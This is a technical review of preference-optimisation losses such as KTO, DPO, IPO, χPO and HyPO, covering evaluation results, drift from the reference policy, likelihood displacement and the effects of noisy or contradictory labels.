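GPT-4 judged most of the early experiments, and its choices may differ from people's. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore sent responses from the two Mistral models trained on all the OpenAssistant data to an annotation company. They started with 256 prompts, each a conversation already under way. Workers chose between the model's response and the one in the dataset, and skipped questions that needed specialist knowledge, such as coding. That left 214 judgements for each model.

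The workers preferred the KTO model's response 72.9% of the time (156 wins) and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time (133 wins). This 10.8-point lead is statistically significant, unlike KTO's 5.2-point lead in the GPT-4 evaluation.

This is good evidence that people liked this KTO model better than this DPO model. It is weaker evidence about the methods, since Ethayarajh and colleagues trained one model with each loss and used DPO's default learning rate for both. The workers also never compared a KTO response directly with a DPO response.

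The human judgements also give a rough idea of how far to trust GPT-4 as a judge. The workers agreed with GPT-4 on 68.7% of the comparisons for KTO and 65.9% of those for DPO, but even two judges choosing independently, with the win rates reported here, would agree on about 57% and 52%. Most later studies rely on automatic judges or tests, and differences of a few points in win rates from automatic judges may not match what people would prefer.

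### Better-tuned comparisons

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each method separately, trying at least 24 combinations from six or more values of β and four learning rates. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, repeated the main experiment with Mistral-7B, and tested mathematical reasoning with two Qwen 2.5 models. The tasks ranged from summarising Reddit posts to following the varied instructions in UltraFeedback.

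They distinguish pairwise losses such as DPO, which depend on the difference between two responses, from pointwise losses, which score each response separately. The pointwise group included APO-Zero, which is the KTO loss with its reference point fixed at zero, but not KTO itself.

After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones on tasks of intermediate difficulty, but the difference largely disappeared on easier or harder tasks. All the methods learned from the same pairs and each used its own best settings, so this difference comes from the loss. Whether a loss compared the policy with a reference model mattered much less.

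Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between pointwise and pairwise losses to biases that differ from prompt to prompt. As with BCO's single threshold, a pointwise loss keeps correcting pairs that the policy already ranks correctly if both implicit rewards are high or both are low. Part of the training therefore goes into adjusting the overall reward level for each prompt, which doesn't affect which response is better. Plausibly, a model with spare capacity can learn both the level and the ranking, and a model that finds the task too hard gains little from either kind of loss.

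The study is a good guide for developers who already have pairs. Splitting the pairs into single labels loses information, and on some tasks this lowers the quality of the model. The study applies less directly to KTO, because KTO's moving reference point removes any bias that all the prompts in a batch share, but not biases that differ between those prompts.

Code naturally comes with single labels, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. To use DPO, developers must pair programs that passed with programs that failed. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with the single-label loss on the same pool of candidate programs.

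| Loss | Seven test scores |
|---|---|
| DPO | 81.7, 76.8, 84.4, 70.6, 36.2, 14.9, 14.2 |
| KTO | 82.3, 78.0, 84.7, 70.9, 36.1, 15.5, 13.8 |

KTO is ahead on five scores and DPO on two, and the largest gap is 1.2 points. In another test, repeating KTO training with three random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points, so chance could produce most of these gaps. KTO can also learn from programming problems whose candidates all passed or all failed, which give DPO no pairs to use, but this brought little visible benefit here.

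### A task where DPO did better

Lee and colleagues tested both losses on reasoning in 2026 and continued with DPO after it consistently beat KTO in preliminary tests. They trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of solutions to maths problems and evaluated it on maths, science and code. The label depended on which model had written the solution. The rejected solution always came from s1-3B, a weak model, and the preferred one came from a stronger model, ranging from s1-7B to Nemotron-49B.

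Such data is difficult for a method based on single labels. Lee and colleagues found that Nemotron-8B got worse when they used SFT to train it on solutions from s1-7B, presumably because it could already write better ones. It improved when they trained it with DPO on pairs of solutions from s1-7B and s1-3B. With DPO, a model can learn what distinguishes a mediocre solution from a poor one without becoming more likely to write the mediocre one. KTO treats the mediocre solution as desirable and raises its probability.

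Right-or-wrong labels also captured surprisingly little of what a model learned from DPO. Lee and colleagues built four sets of pairs from one model's solutions, with every combination of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected positions. Nemotron-8B's accuracy on maths was about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after training on any of the four sets. Preferring a right answer to a wrong one, as is normal, worked best, but even the reverse improved the model slightly. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the useful signal is in the quality of the reasoning, which a check of the final answer doesn't measure.

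Tuning may also explain some of KTO's deficit. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a learning rate that suits DPO is usually too low for KTO.

### Fresh responses matter more than the choice of loss

The largest differences in recent experiments are between training on fixed data and training on responses the policy has just written. Liu and colleagues measured this gap with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the fixed dataset, the original model answered prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model labelled the responses. For online training, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, the same reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The researchers trained the policy on these pairs, then repeated the process with new prompts and the updated policy.

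They used the KTO, DPO and GRPO losses. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They doubled KTO's batch size so that it took as many steps as DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training | KTO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | 17.4 | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| Fixed data, humanline version | 22.2 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
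| Fresh responses | 22.5 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Fresh responses, humanline version | 22.8 | 26.8 | 26.1 |

Fresh responses multiplied the win rate by 1.3 for KTO, 1.4 for DPO and 1.6 for GRPO, whereas KTO and DPO differ by less than a point on fixed data. DPO is ahead in every row, by 0.7 to 4 points, but the standard error of such a difference is about 2 points, so only the largest gap is convincing by itself. KTO and DPO shared a learning rate here too, but on fixed data it was 5 × 10⁻⁶, the rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. DPO's lead is therefore unlikely to come from a rate that was too low for KTO.

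The humanline version of each loss makes two changes. Before each update, the training software copies the policy's current weights into the reference model, so the reference is always one step behind the policy and the log-ratios measure only the latest change. It also limits each token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 nats, so a token that has become ten times as likely counts as only 4.5 times as likely and has no influence on the update.

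With these changes, training on fixed data matched training on fresh responses for all three losses. Most of the gain came from the regular copying, and limiting the log-ratios wasn't enough without it. Copying every four steps worked as well as copying every step. A schedule that copied the weights after an update and much less often did much worse. The humanline version of GRPO took about twice as long as ordinary training on fixed data, while GRPO with fresh responses took more than 12 times as long.

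This result complicates the usual explanation for the gap, which is that training requires feedback on the policy's current responses. In the runs with fresh responses, Liu and colleagues also reset the reference model to the current policy at the start of each round, while the ordinary runs on fixed data kept the same reference throughout. Some of the apparent benefit of fresh responses may therefore come from updating the reference model.

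Zhang and colleagues identified a different contributor, training on fresh responses, in experiments with DPO alone. They trained Pythia-2.8B on prompts from Anthropic-HH and used a larger reward model in place of human annotators and judges. DPO on fixed pairs had an average win rate of 63.3%, and three rounds of training on fresh responses raised it to 72.7%. The iterative method needs a separate preference model, trained on the original pairs, to label the fresh responses.

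To see how much this model contributes, they used its predictions to soften the labels of the original pairs, without adding fresh responses. A soft label might give A a 70% chance of beating B, where the original label records only that A won. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, which closes half the gap. Plain comparisons and thumbs-up labels both discard this information about how strong a preference is. Discarding it can't explain the gap that Liu and colleagues found, because they labelled the fixed and fresh responses with the same reward model.

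The humanline version also depends on suitable data. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-27B with DPO on two fixed datasets with the same prompts but responses from different models.

| Who wrote the responses | Ordinary DPO | Humanline DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.6 | 67.5 |

Fresh responses gave 66.5, and the humanline version matched that only with the data from Gemma-2-9B. Changing the model that wrote the responses added 8 to 11 points, far more than any difference between KTO and DPO in this study. The choice of model doesn't always matter this much, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct got similar results from the same two datasets.

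Liu and colleagues suggest checking the probability that the starting model assigns to the responses. When they sorted a dataset by average log-probability per token, training on the lowest quarter produced a significantly worse model than training on the rest. In that quarter, the typical token had a probability between 36% and 70%.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a live product would probably pass this check, because users rate responses written by a recent version of the model. Many public comparison datasets contain responses from older or unrelated models. A developer choosing between such a dataset and recent clicks may therefore do better with the clicks, even if DPO is the slightly better loss when both kinds of data come from the same source.

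## Does the loss keep the model close to the reference policy?

Neither the KTO loss nor the DPO loss contains a term that would stop the policy from drifting away from the reference policy. A higher β usually means less drift in practice, but β mainly sets how soon the drift slows down. People often make the stronger claim that β and the log-ratio hold the policy near the reference policy, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for example, write that β in KTO has a similar effect to β in DPO, where it controls the policy's drift.

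### When one response always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) argues that DPO stops keeping the model close to the reference policy when everyone prefers the same response. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers $y_1$. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward difference. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and an infinite difference divided by any β is still infinite. The best policy therefore never produces $y_2$, whatever the value of β.

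People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small group of annotators will often agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer $y_1$, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. Azar and colleagues suggest that this problem affects RLHF less than DPO because RLHF's reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty can still balance them.

IPO, an alternative with a squared loss, starts from a reward that can't become infinite, the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. In the example, $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and ties with itself, so its reward is 0.75, and the reward of $y_2$ is 0.25. The best policy then gives $y_1$ a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$.

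| β | Probability of $y_1$, DPO | Probability of $y_1$, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 100% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 51.2% |

Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses, where A was preferred to both B and C, and B was preferred to C. DPO put all the probability on A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β rose. These policies had only one adjustable number per response and trained for 18,000 steps, so they could approach the limit.

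A language model usually stops much earlier. Suppose again that gradient descent could change the log-probabilities directly, with a step size of 10 and β = 0.1. DPO would need about 14 updates to open a gap of 10 nats between the two log-ratios, 760 for 50 nats and 110,000 for 100. With β = 1, the gradient would fade at gaps one tenth as large. So β limits drift in a short training run, but the amount of drift also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

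### The same test for KTO

KTO behaves similarly if we hold the reference point $z_0$ at zero. Suppose $y_1$ is desirable and $y_2$ undesirable, with both label weights at 1. The average loss is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-\sigma(\beta r_1)+\sigma(\beta r_2)\big],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the log-ratios of the two responses. Moving probability from $y_2$ to $y_1$ raises $r_1$ and lowers $r_2$, and both changes reduce the loss.

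| Probability of $y_1$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Average loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.683 | −3.91 | 0.443 |
| 0.999999 | 0.693 | −13.1 | 0.347 |

The loss approaches 0.241 as the probability of $y_2$ approaches zero, but no policy that gives $y_2$ any probability reaches that value. A different β changes this limit, but the loss still falls as the probability of $y_2$ approaches zero.

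Saturation slows KTO about as much as it slows DPO. In the same idealised setting, lowering the log-probability of an undesirable response by 50 nats takes about 1,600 updates, and lowering it by 100 nats takes about 220,000. Estimating $z_0$ from each batch changes these speeds, but no gradient passes through $z_0$, so it can't pull the policy back toward the reference policy.

KTO's loss also has no minimum at any finite log-ratio when users disagree about a response. If 70% of users mark the response desirable and 30% mark it undesirable, the average loss is $0.7-0.4\,\sigma(\beta r)$, which keeps falling as the log-ratio $r$ rises. With $-\log\sigma$ in place of the sigmoid, the same labels would give a minimum at $r = 8.5$ nats for β = 0.1.

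### Stored responses and the policy's own responses

DPO does contain something like a penalty, as Tang and colleagues show by approximating the loss near the starting point. For a small gap $h$ between the two log-ratios,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta h)\approx 0.693-\frac{\beta h}{2}+\frac{(\beta h)^2}{8}.$$

The middle term favours the preferred response, and the squared term penalises a large gap. The same calculation for KTO gives

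$$1-\sigma(\beta z)\approx \frac12-\frac{\beta z}{4}+\frac{(\beta z)^3}{48},$$

where $z$ is the log-ratio minus the reference point. The squared term is missing, because the sigmoid has no curvature at its centre. Near the reference policy, KTO therefore lacks even the weak penalty in DPO.

DPO also averages its squared penalty over stored responses, when it should use responses sampled from the policy. Tang and colleagues prove that the gradient of half the squared log-ratio, averaged over sampled responses, equals the gradient of the KL divergence. The average over stored responses can differ greatly from the average over sampled ones if the policy shifts towards text that the dataset doesn't contain.

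For example, suppose the dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and training moves probability to a third response.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_\theta$ | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| $y_2$ | 0.3 | 0.03 | −2.30 |
| $y_3$ (not in the dataset) | 0.2 | 0.92 | 1.53 |

The gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is still zero, so the DPO loss is still 0.693. With $z_0$ at zero, the average KTO loss for one desirable and one undesirable response is also unchanged at 0.5. But the KL divergence has risen from 0 to 1.22 nats, and the policy now gives $y_3$, which nobody has judged, 92% of the time. If the reference policy had given $y_3$ a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 12.4 nats, and neither loss would have changed.

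Tang and colleagues measured the squared penalty on stored responses and the KL divergence while training models to summarise text. The two rose together when β was large, but when β was small, the policy moved further from the reference policy and the relationship weakened. Even where the relationship was strong, the KL divergence ranged from about 0.3 to 30 nats and the squared penalty from about 0.03 to 3. Both ranges span a factor of 100, although Tang and colleagues describe the KL divergence as varying far more drastically.

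These experiments also support the advice to tune β. Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter model as the judge and checked the policies throughout 20,000 training steps. As the KL divergence grew, quality first rose and then fell. With DPO's loss, β = 0.01 easily led to a large divergence and poor summaries, β = 100 kept the policy too close to its starting point, and a value around 1 worked best.

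### Penalising the policy's own responses

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the concept of coverage to analyze how much harm text outside the dataset can do. The reference policy covers another policy well if no response is much more likely under the other policy than under the reference. The paper proves that if the reference gives some response zero probability, a policy can fit the true rewards closely on all the reference's responses and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The policy only has to put a little probability on the missing response, where the loss is never evaluated.

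RLHF has a limit that DPO lacks. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, no policy can gain more than $2R$ in average reward over the reference. The reference pays no KL penalty, so the best policy can't pay more than it gains:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 2R$$

With $R=1$ and β = 0.1, the divergence is at most 20 nats. This argument holds only if the scores are bounded. Developers can clip a reward model's scores, but DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio, which has no natural limit.

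Ordinary language models give every token some probability, so the divergence between them can't be infinite. But a response can be so rare under the reference that this makes little practical difference. The limit for RLHF is also weaker than it looks. Song and colleagues show that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some responses exponentially more likely.

Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds the KL penalty that DPO lacks. Each training step computes the usual DPO loss on stored pairs, samples new responses from the policy, and uses their log-ratios to reduce the KL divergence from the reference policy. The new responses need no labels or reward model. The software multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by that response's log-ratio, treated as a constant, which gives a correct estimate of the KL gradient.

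Song and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with two Pythia models, training each version three times. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

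The DPO figures are the most direct evidence here against the claim that the loss keeps the policy close to the reference. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token, which means the policy typically made each token in its summaries nearly four times as likely as the reference did. HyPO reduced the drift considerably, to 49 nats, but the policy was still far from the reference.

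The penalty also seemed to help when Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0 to 28.4, and HyPO raised it to 30.7. On MT-Bench, a test of conversations, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

A developer could add HyPO's KL term to KTO, since the term uses neither pairs nor labels. The main drawback is having to sample responses during training, which offline methods are meant to avoid. Even with this term, HyPO's summaries had a lower win rate than PPO's in comparable published results.

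### Is the KL divergence the right penalty?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that even a true KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, in which training exploits errors in the learned reward, so the policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality falls. The learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, but its average error can be larger for a new policy, which may favour the responses where the reward is wrong.

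If $e(y)$ is the error on a response and $\rho(y)$ is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}|e|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\rho]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^2]}.$$

The average of ρ over the policy's responses therefore limits how badly errors in the reward can harm the policy. Up to constants, this average is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. The KL divergence averages $\log\rho$, which grows much more slowly. Before weighting by its probability, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 1,000 to the average of ρ and 6.9 to the KL divergence.

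Huang and colleagues use both penalties in χPO, which changes one line of DPO. The implicit reward becomes

$$\beta(\rho+\log\rho)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\beta\log\rho.$$

With the extra ρ, a much smaller increase in probability can account for a given reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 9 times.

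χPO also clips the reward difference between the two responses. A pair has no further effect on training once its difference reaches the limit, so one unanimous comparison can't push the gap up forever.

Huang and colleagues use a small example, given here with numbers for a dataset of ten comparisons. Neither A nor B appears in the data, so the comparisons can't show which of them is good, and the learned reward ranks them in the wrong order. Both methods use β = 0.1.

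| Response | True reward | Learned reward | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| A | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

The true average reward is 0.30 for the reference policy, 0.03 for DPO and 0.36 for χPO. DPO puts nearly all its probability on a response that nobody judged. But raising β to 0.5 would lift DPO's average to about 0.33, so tuning β fixes most of the problem in this case. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no value of β works well for DPO.

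χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the reference covers well, given enough data. The error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is the average of ρ for the policy we want to match. Bounds for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

The proof assumes that both responses in every pair were sampled from the reference policy, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the model can represent the best policy, and that its implicit rewards are bounded. Many public datasets don't meet the first condition. $C$ can also be enormous for text. For a policy that always gives one particular response, $C$ is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference, or about $10^{60}$ for the earlier 200-token example. The guarantee is therefore useful only for policies that spread their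 probability over many responses, much as the reference does.

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They ran each setting three times, and GPT-4o judged the results.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
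| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a low β and to long training, and it also had a lower KL divergence at the same β. But the same β is a stronger constraint in χPO, because of the extra ρ. When each method uses its best setting, the difference is only 0.7 points, which is well within the error. A developer who tunes DPO carefully and stops early may gain little from switching.

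### Why good responses become less likely

Drift can also lower the probability of the preferred responses, as in hypothetical run B from the discussion of training logs. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It is possible under DPO because the loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, but that doesn't explain why training would lower the probability of preferred responses.

One reason DPO can make both responses less likely is that they are similar. Two solutions to a maths problem may differ in a single number, so an update that lowers the probability of the wrong solution also lowers the probability of most of the text in the right one. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the log-probabilities are (1, 1) for the preferred response and (2, 1) for the dispreferred one. At the start, DPO moves the parameters in the direction of the difference, (−1,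 0). For a small step of size $s$, the preferred log-probability falls by $s$ and the dispreferred one falls by $2s$. The loss decreases because the gap between them widens, even though both responses have become less likely.

*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and shows a training run in which the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines. When a preference pair is split into one desirable and one undesirable example, KTO's first update has the same direction as DPO's, so it can also lower both probabilities. KTO's loss increases when a desirable response loses probability, but the sigmoid saturates, so the correction weakens as the log-ratio falls further below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable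 responses both decline when the learning rate is too high.

A preferred response can also lose probability because its implicit reward is too high. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability when its true win rate is higher than the implicit rewards predict. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should therefore become less likely if the implicit rewards predict 70%.

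A fall in the preferred response's likelihood isn't always bad, because that response may not be the best one possible. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose scores depend on two shared parameters, so that $y_2$ always scores halfway between $y_1$ and $y_3$. Each starts with a probability of one third. If the data contain only a preference for $y_2$ over $y_1$, training raises the probability of $y_3$, since its score lies further in the same direction. By the time $y_1$ has fallen to 1.6%, $y_2$ has fallen to 11.7% and $y_3$ has risen to 86.7%.

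This is an improvement if $y_3$ is better than $y_2$, and a serious failure if it is not. In the χPO example, DPO extrapolated in the same way and chose the wrong response, while the probability of the safe answer fell from 50% to 6.3%. We can't tell from the stored responses which case we are in.

Several recent methods try to prevent displacement.

- *SLIME* (2026) adds a small imitation term that raises the preferred response, penalises very low token probabilities in the rejected one, and stops widening the gap at a fixed margin. The resulting models beat DPO on conversation tests with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, but DPO ran with only one value of β. The method has no reference model, so it protects good responses without keeping the policy close to anything.
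- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures, chosen so that the probabilities of both responses don't head to zero.
- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids following DPO's gradient. It looks for small changes to the parameters that raise the preferred response and lower the other one.

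Adding an imitation term to the loss may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with an added SFT term can still fail when the data cover alternative responses poorly. The SFT term raises the probability of known good responses but provides no information about which unseen responses are bad.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, question whether probabilities are the right thing to compare, because similar text can differ in meaning. For example, "Hi there" is close in meaning to "Good morning to you", but shares more of its text with "Hit there". Their method instead compares the two models' internal representations. Two small networks learn to distinguish the policy's representations from the reference model's, and the policy is trained to make them indistinguishable. Adding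 this penalty to DPO-style losses improved results on AlpacaEval 2. However, the representations come from stored responses, so the penalty still doesn't directly measure the policy's own outputs.

### KTO without a reference model

If the reference policy were essential for keeping the model on course, removing it should do obvious damage. The version of KTO that Ethayarajh and colleagues trained without a reference model tests this. It assumes equal reference probabilities for all responses, so the distance from the reference point simplifies to

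$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. (The KTO paper prints a minus sign before the entropy, but its definitions give a plus.) A response counts as a gain if it is more likely than the policy's typical response.

This version scored lower than standard KTO on all four tests for which the paper reports both. It did better than DPO on GSM8K and BBH and slightly worse on exam questions and programming. On GSM8K, it scored 6 points lower than standard KTO, a gap only slightly larger than the standard error if that test had 200 questions, so the evidence that the reference model helps is weak.

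The simplified formula may explain why this version was also harder to tune. In standard KTO, every log-ratio starts at zero, so every example has full weight. Without the reference model, a long or unusual response can start 40 nats below the policy's typical log-probability, where the sigmoid is nearly flat at β = 0.1. Such examples have almost no influence on training from the first step, for reasons unrelated to their quality.

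## What happens when the labels are noisy, contradictory or biased?

Users click the wrong button, disagree with one another and approve of answers that flatter them. KTO still works fairly well when some labels are wrong at random, and when users disagree, it trains the model towards the majority's preference. It does not correct for a mistake that most users share, such as preferring a comforting answer to a true one.

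### Wrong labels

Suppose users click the wrong button a fraction ε of the time, at random. If a response has loss $\ell$ with the correct label and both label weights are 1, its loss with the wrong label is $1-\ell$, because the two losses are $\sigma(\beta z)$ and $1-\sigma(\beta z)$. The average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell+\varepsilon\,(1-\ell)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell.$$

If 20% of the labels are wrong at random and the reference point is held fixed, the average gradient for each response shrinks to 60% of its original size but keeps its direction. These mistakes therefore slow KTO down without changing which responses it makes more likely.

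Suppose ten users judge ten bad answers that the policy can't tell apart, and a few click thumbs-up by mistake. All ten answers have the same log-ratio, so under KTO all ten labels produce gradients of the same size, and the policy learns to avoid the answers as long as most of the labels are correct. Under the log-sigmoid loss, $-\log\sigma$, the gradients from the mistaken labels grow as the answers become rarer, and training stops when they cancel the gradients from the correct labels. At β = 0.1, this happens 22 nats below the reference point if one label is wrong, when the answers are so rare that the mistake hardly matters. If four labels are wrong, it happens only 4 nats below.

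Saturation weakens correct and mistaken labels alike on any response whose reward is far from the reference point. KTO also follows the pattern shared by the majority of similar examples, which can reduce the effect of correct labels. Suppose nine confident answers about drug doses are wrong and labeled undesirable, while a tenth is right and labeled desirable. If the policy can't yet distinguish them, the nine undesirable labels make the right answer less likely too. By the time the policy can tell them apart, saturation may have removed most of the influence of the right answer's label.

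Unequal label weights can also keep contradictory labels from canceling out. If a thumbs-up click has ten times the weight of a thumbs-down click, one mistaken thumbs-up outweighs nine correct thumbs-down clicks, and training makes the bad response more likely.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for paired data that is noisy or contradictory enough, and DPO otherwise, because KTO may underfit data with few of these problems. They use the same argument to explain why KTO did well on public datasets, where the judgements came from many people with different tastes, and on UltraFeedback, where they came from an AI model. This is plausible, but their experiments varied the loss and the amount of data, not the share of wrong labels. KTO's lead on UltraFeedback could also come from the learning rate or the number of updates.

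The calculation above assumes that mistakes are random, but real mistakes often aren't. Many users can't check whether a program works, so they may approve of broken code that looks tidy. If more than half of users make this mistake, $1-2\varepsilon$ becomes negative and training makes the model more likely to write such code.

### When users disagree

Now suppose nobody makes a mistake, but people want different things. For one prompt, a share $p$ of annotators prefers response $a$ and the rest prefer $b$. With $u$ for the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, the average DPO loss is

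$$-p\log\sigma(u)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

It is lowest when $\sigma(u)=p$. Writing $u$ in terms of probabilities gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(b\mid x)}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}.$$

DPO's best policy therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by a factor that depends on the size of the majority. For $p=0.6$ and β = 0.1, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference policy makes $b$ 100 times as likely as $a$, the trained policy still favours $b$, by 63% to 37%, although most people prefer $a$.

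Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as a weakness of DPO. It could easily occur with real text, because a factor of 58 is only 4 nats. Over a 200-token response, the difference reaches 4 nats if the reference policy gives each token of $b$ a probability about 2% higher than the matching token of $a$.

But this result is optimal under the KL-regularised RLHF objective. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% majority corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 1.5$, or 0.405. The optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by $e^{0.405/\beta}$, the same factor of 58 when β is 0.1. A developer who chooses that value has decided that a narrow majority shouldn't override a strong tendency in the reference policy. Lowering β to 0.08 raises the factor to 159, which is enough for $a$ to win.

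This reply defends DPO's consistency with its objective, but it doesn't show that the objective settles disagreements well. The reference policy may favour $b$ only because $b$'s wording is more common on the internet, and it isn't obvious why that should count against what most people want.

### Does KTO always choose the majority's response?

To train KTO on the same data, we split each preference for $a$ over $b$ into a desirable label for $a$ and an undesirable one for $b$, and do the reverse for each preference for $b$. With both label weights at 1, the average loss is

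$$\frac12-\frac{2p-1}{2}\big[\sigma(u_a)-\sigma(u_b)\big],$$

where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are β times each response's log-ratio minus the reference point. The majority is more than half, so $2p-1$ is positive, and the loss falls when $u_a$ rises or $u_b$ falls.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues concluded that the optimal KTO policy always produces $a$, however small the majority. Their proof did not account for the reference point moving with the policy. As the probability of $a$ approaches 1, the KL divergence approaches the log-ratio of $a$. The difference between them, $u_a$, then returns to zero.

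The following table shows the effect for two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with β = 1, $p=0.6$ and the exact KL divergence as the reference point.

| Probability of $a$ | $u_a$ | $u_b$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50000 |
| 0.9 | 0.220 | −1.98 | 0.45669 |
| 0.995 | 0.026 | −5.27 | 0.44985 |
| 0.9999 | 0.001 | −9.21 | 0.44999 |
| approaching 1 | approaches 0 | falls without limit | approaches 0.45 |

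The loss is lowest when the probability of $a$ is about 0.995, not 1. The size of the majority only scales the loss, so that probability is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

In this example, the difference between 0.995 and 1 hardly matters, and at β = 0.1 it disappears because the loss keeps falling as the probability of $a$ rises to 1. The theorem fails badly when the reference policy strongly favours the minority's response. If it favours $b$ by 30 nats and β is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy produces $a$ only about 53.5% of the time. That is still far more often than under DPO, whose factor of 58 would barely change odds of ten trillion to one against $a$.

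The revised theorem is weaker, stating only that each KTO update raises the probability of $a$ relative to $b$. This is correct for two responses, because the software holds the reference point fixed during an update. It also describes training better than the position of the loss's minimum does. In the table's example, updates would keep raising the probability of $a$ past 0.995, even though the loss then starts to rise, because the gradient leaves out the change in the reference point. With enough steps, the policy would approach the 2024 theorem's answer, but more and more slowly. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the revision left their theoretical claims unchanged, but showing that each update moves towards the majority's choice does not show that the optimal policy always favours it.

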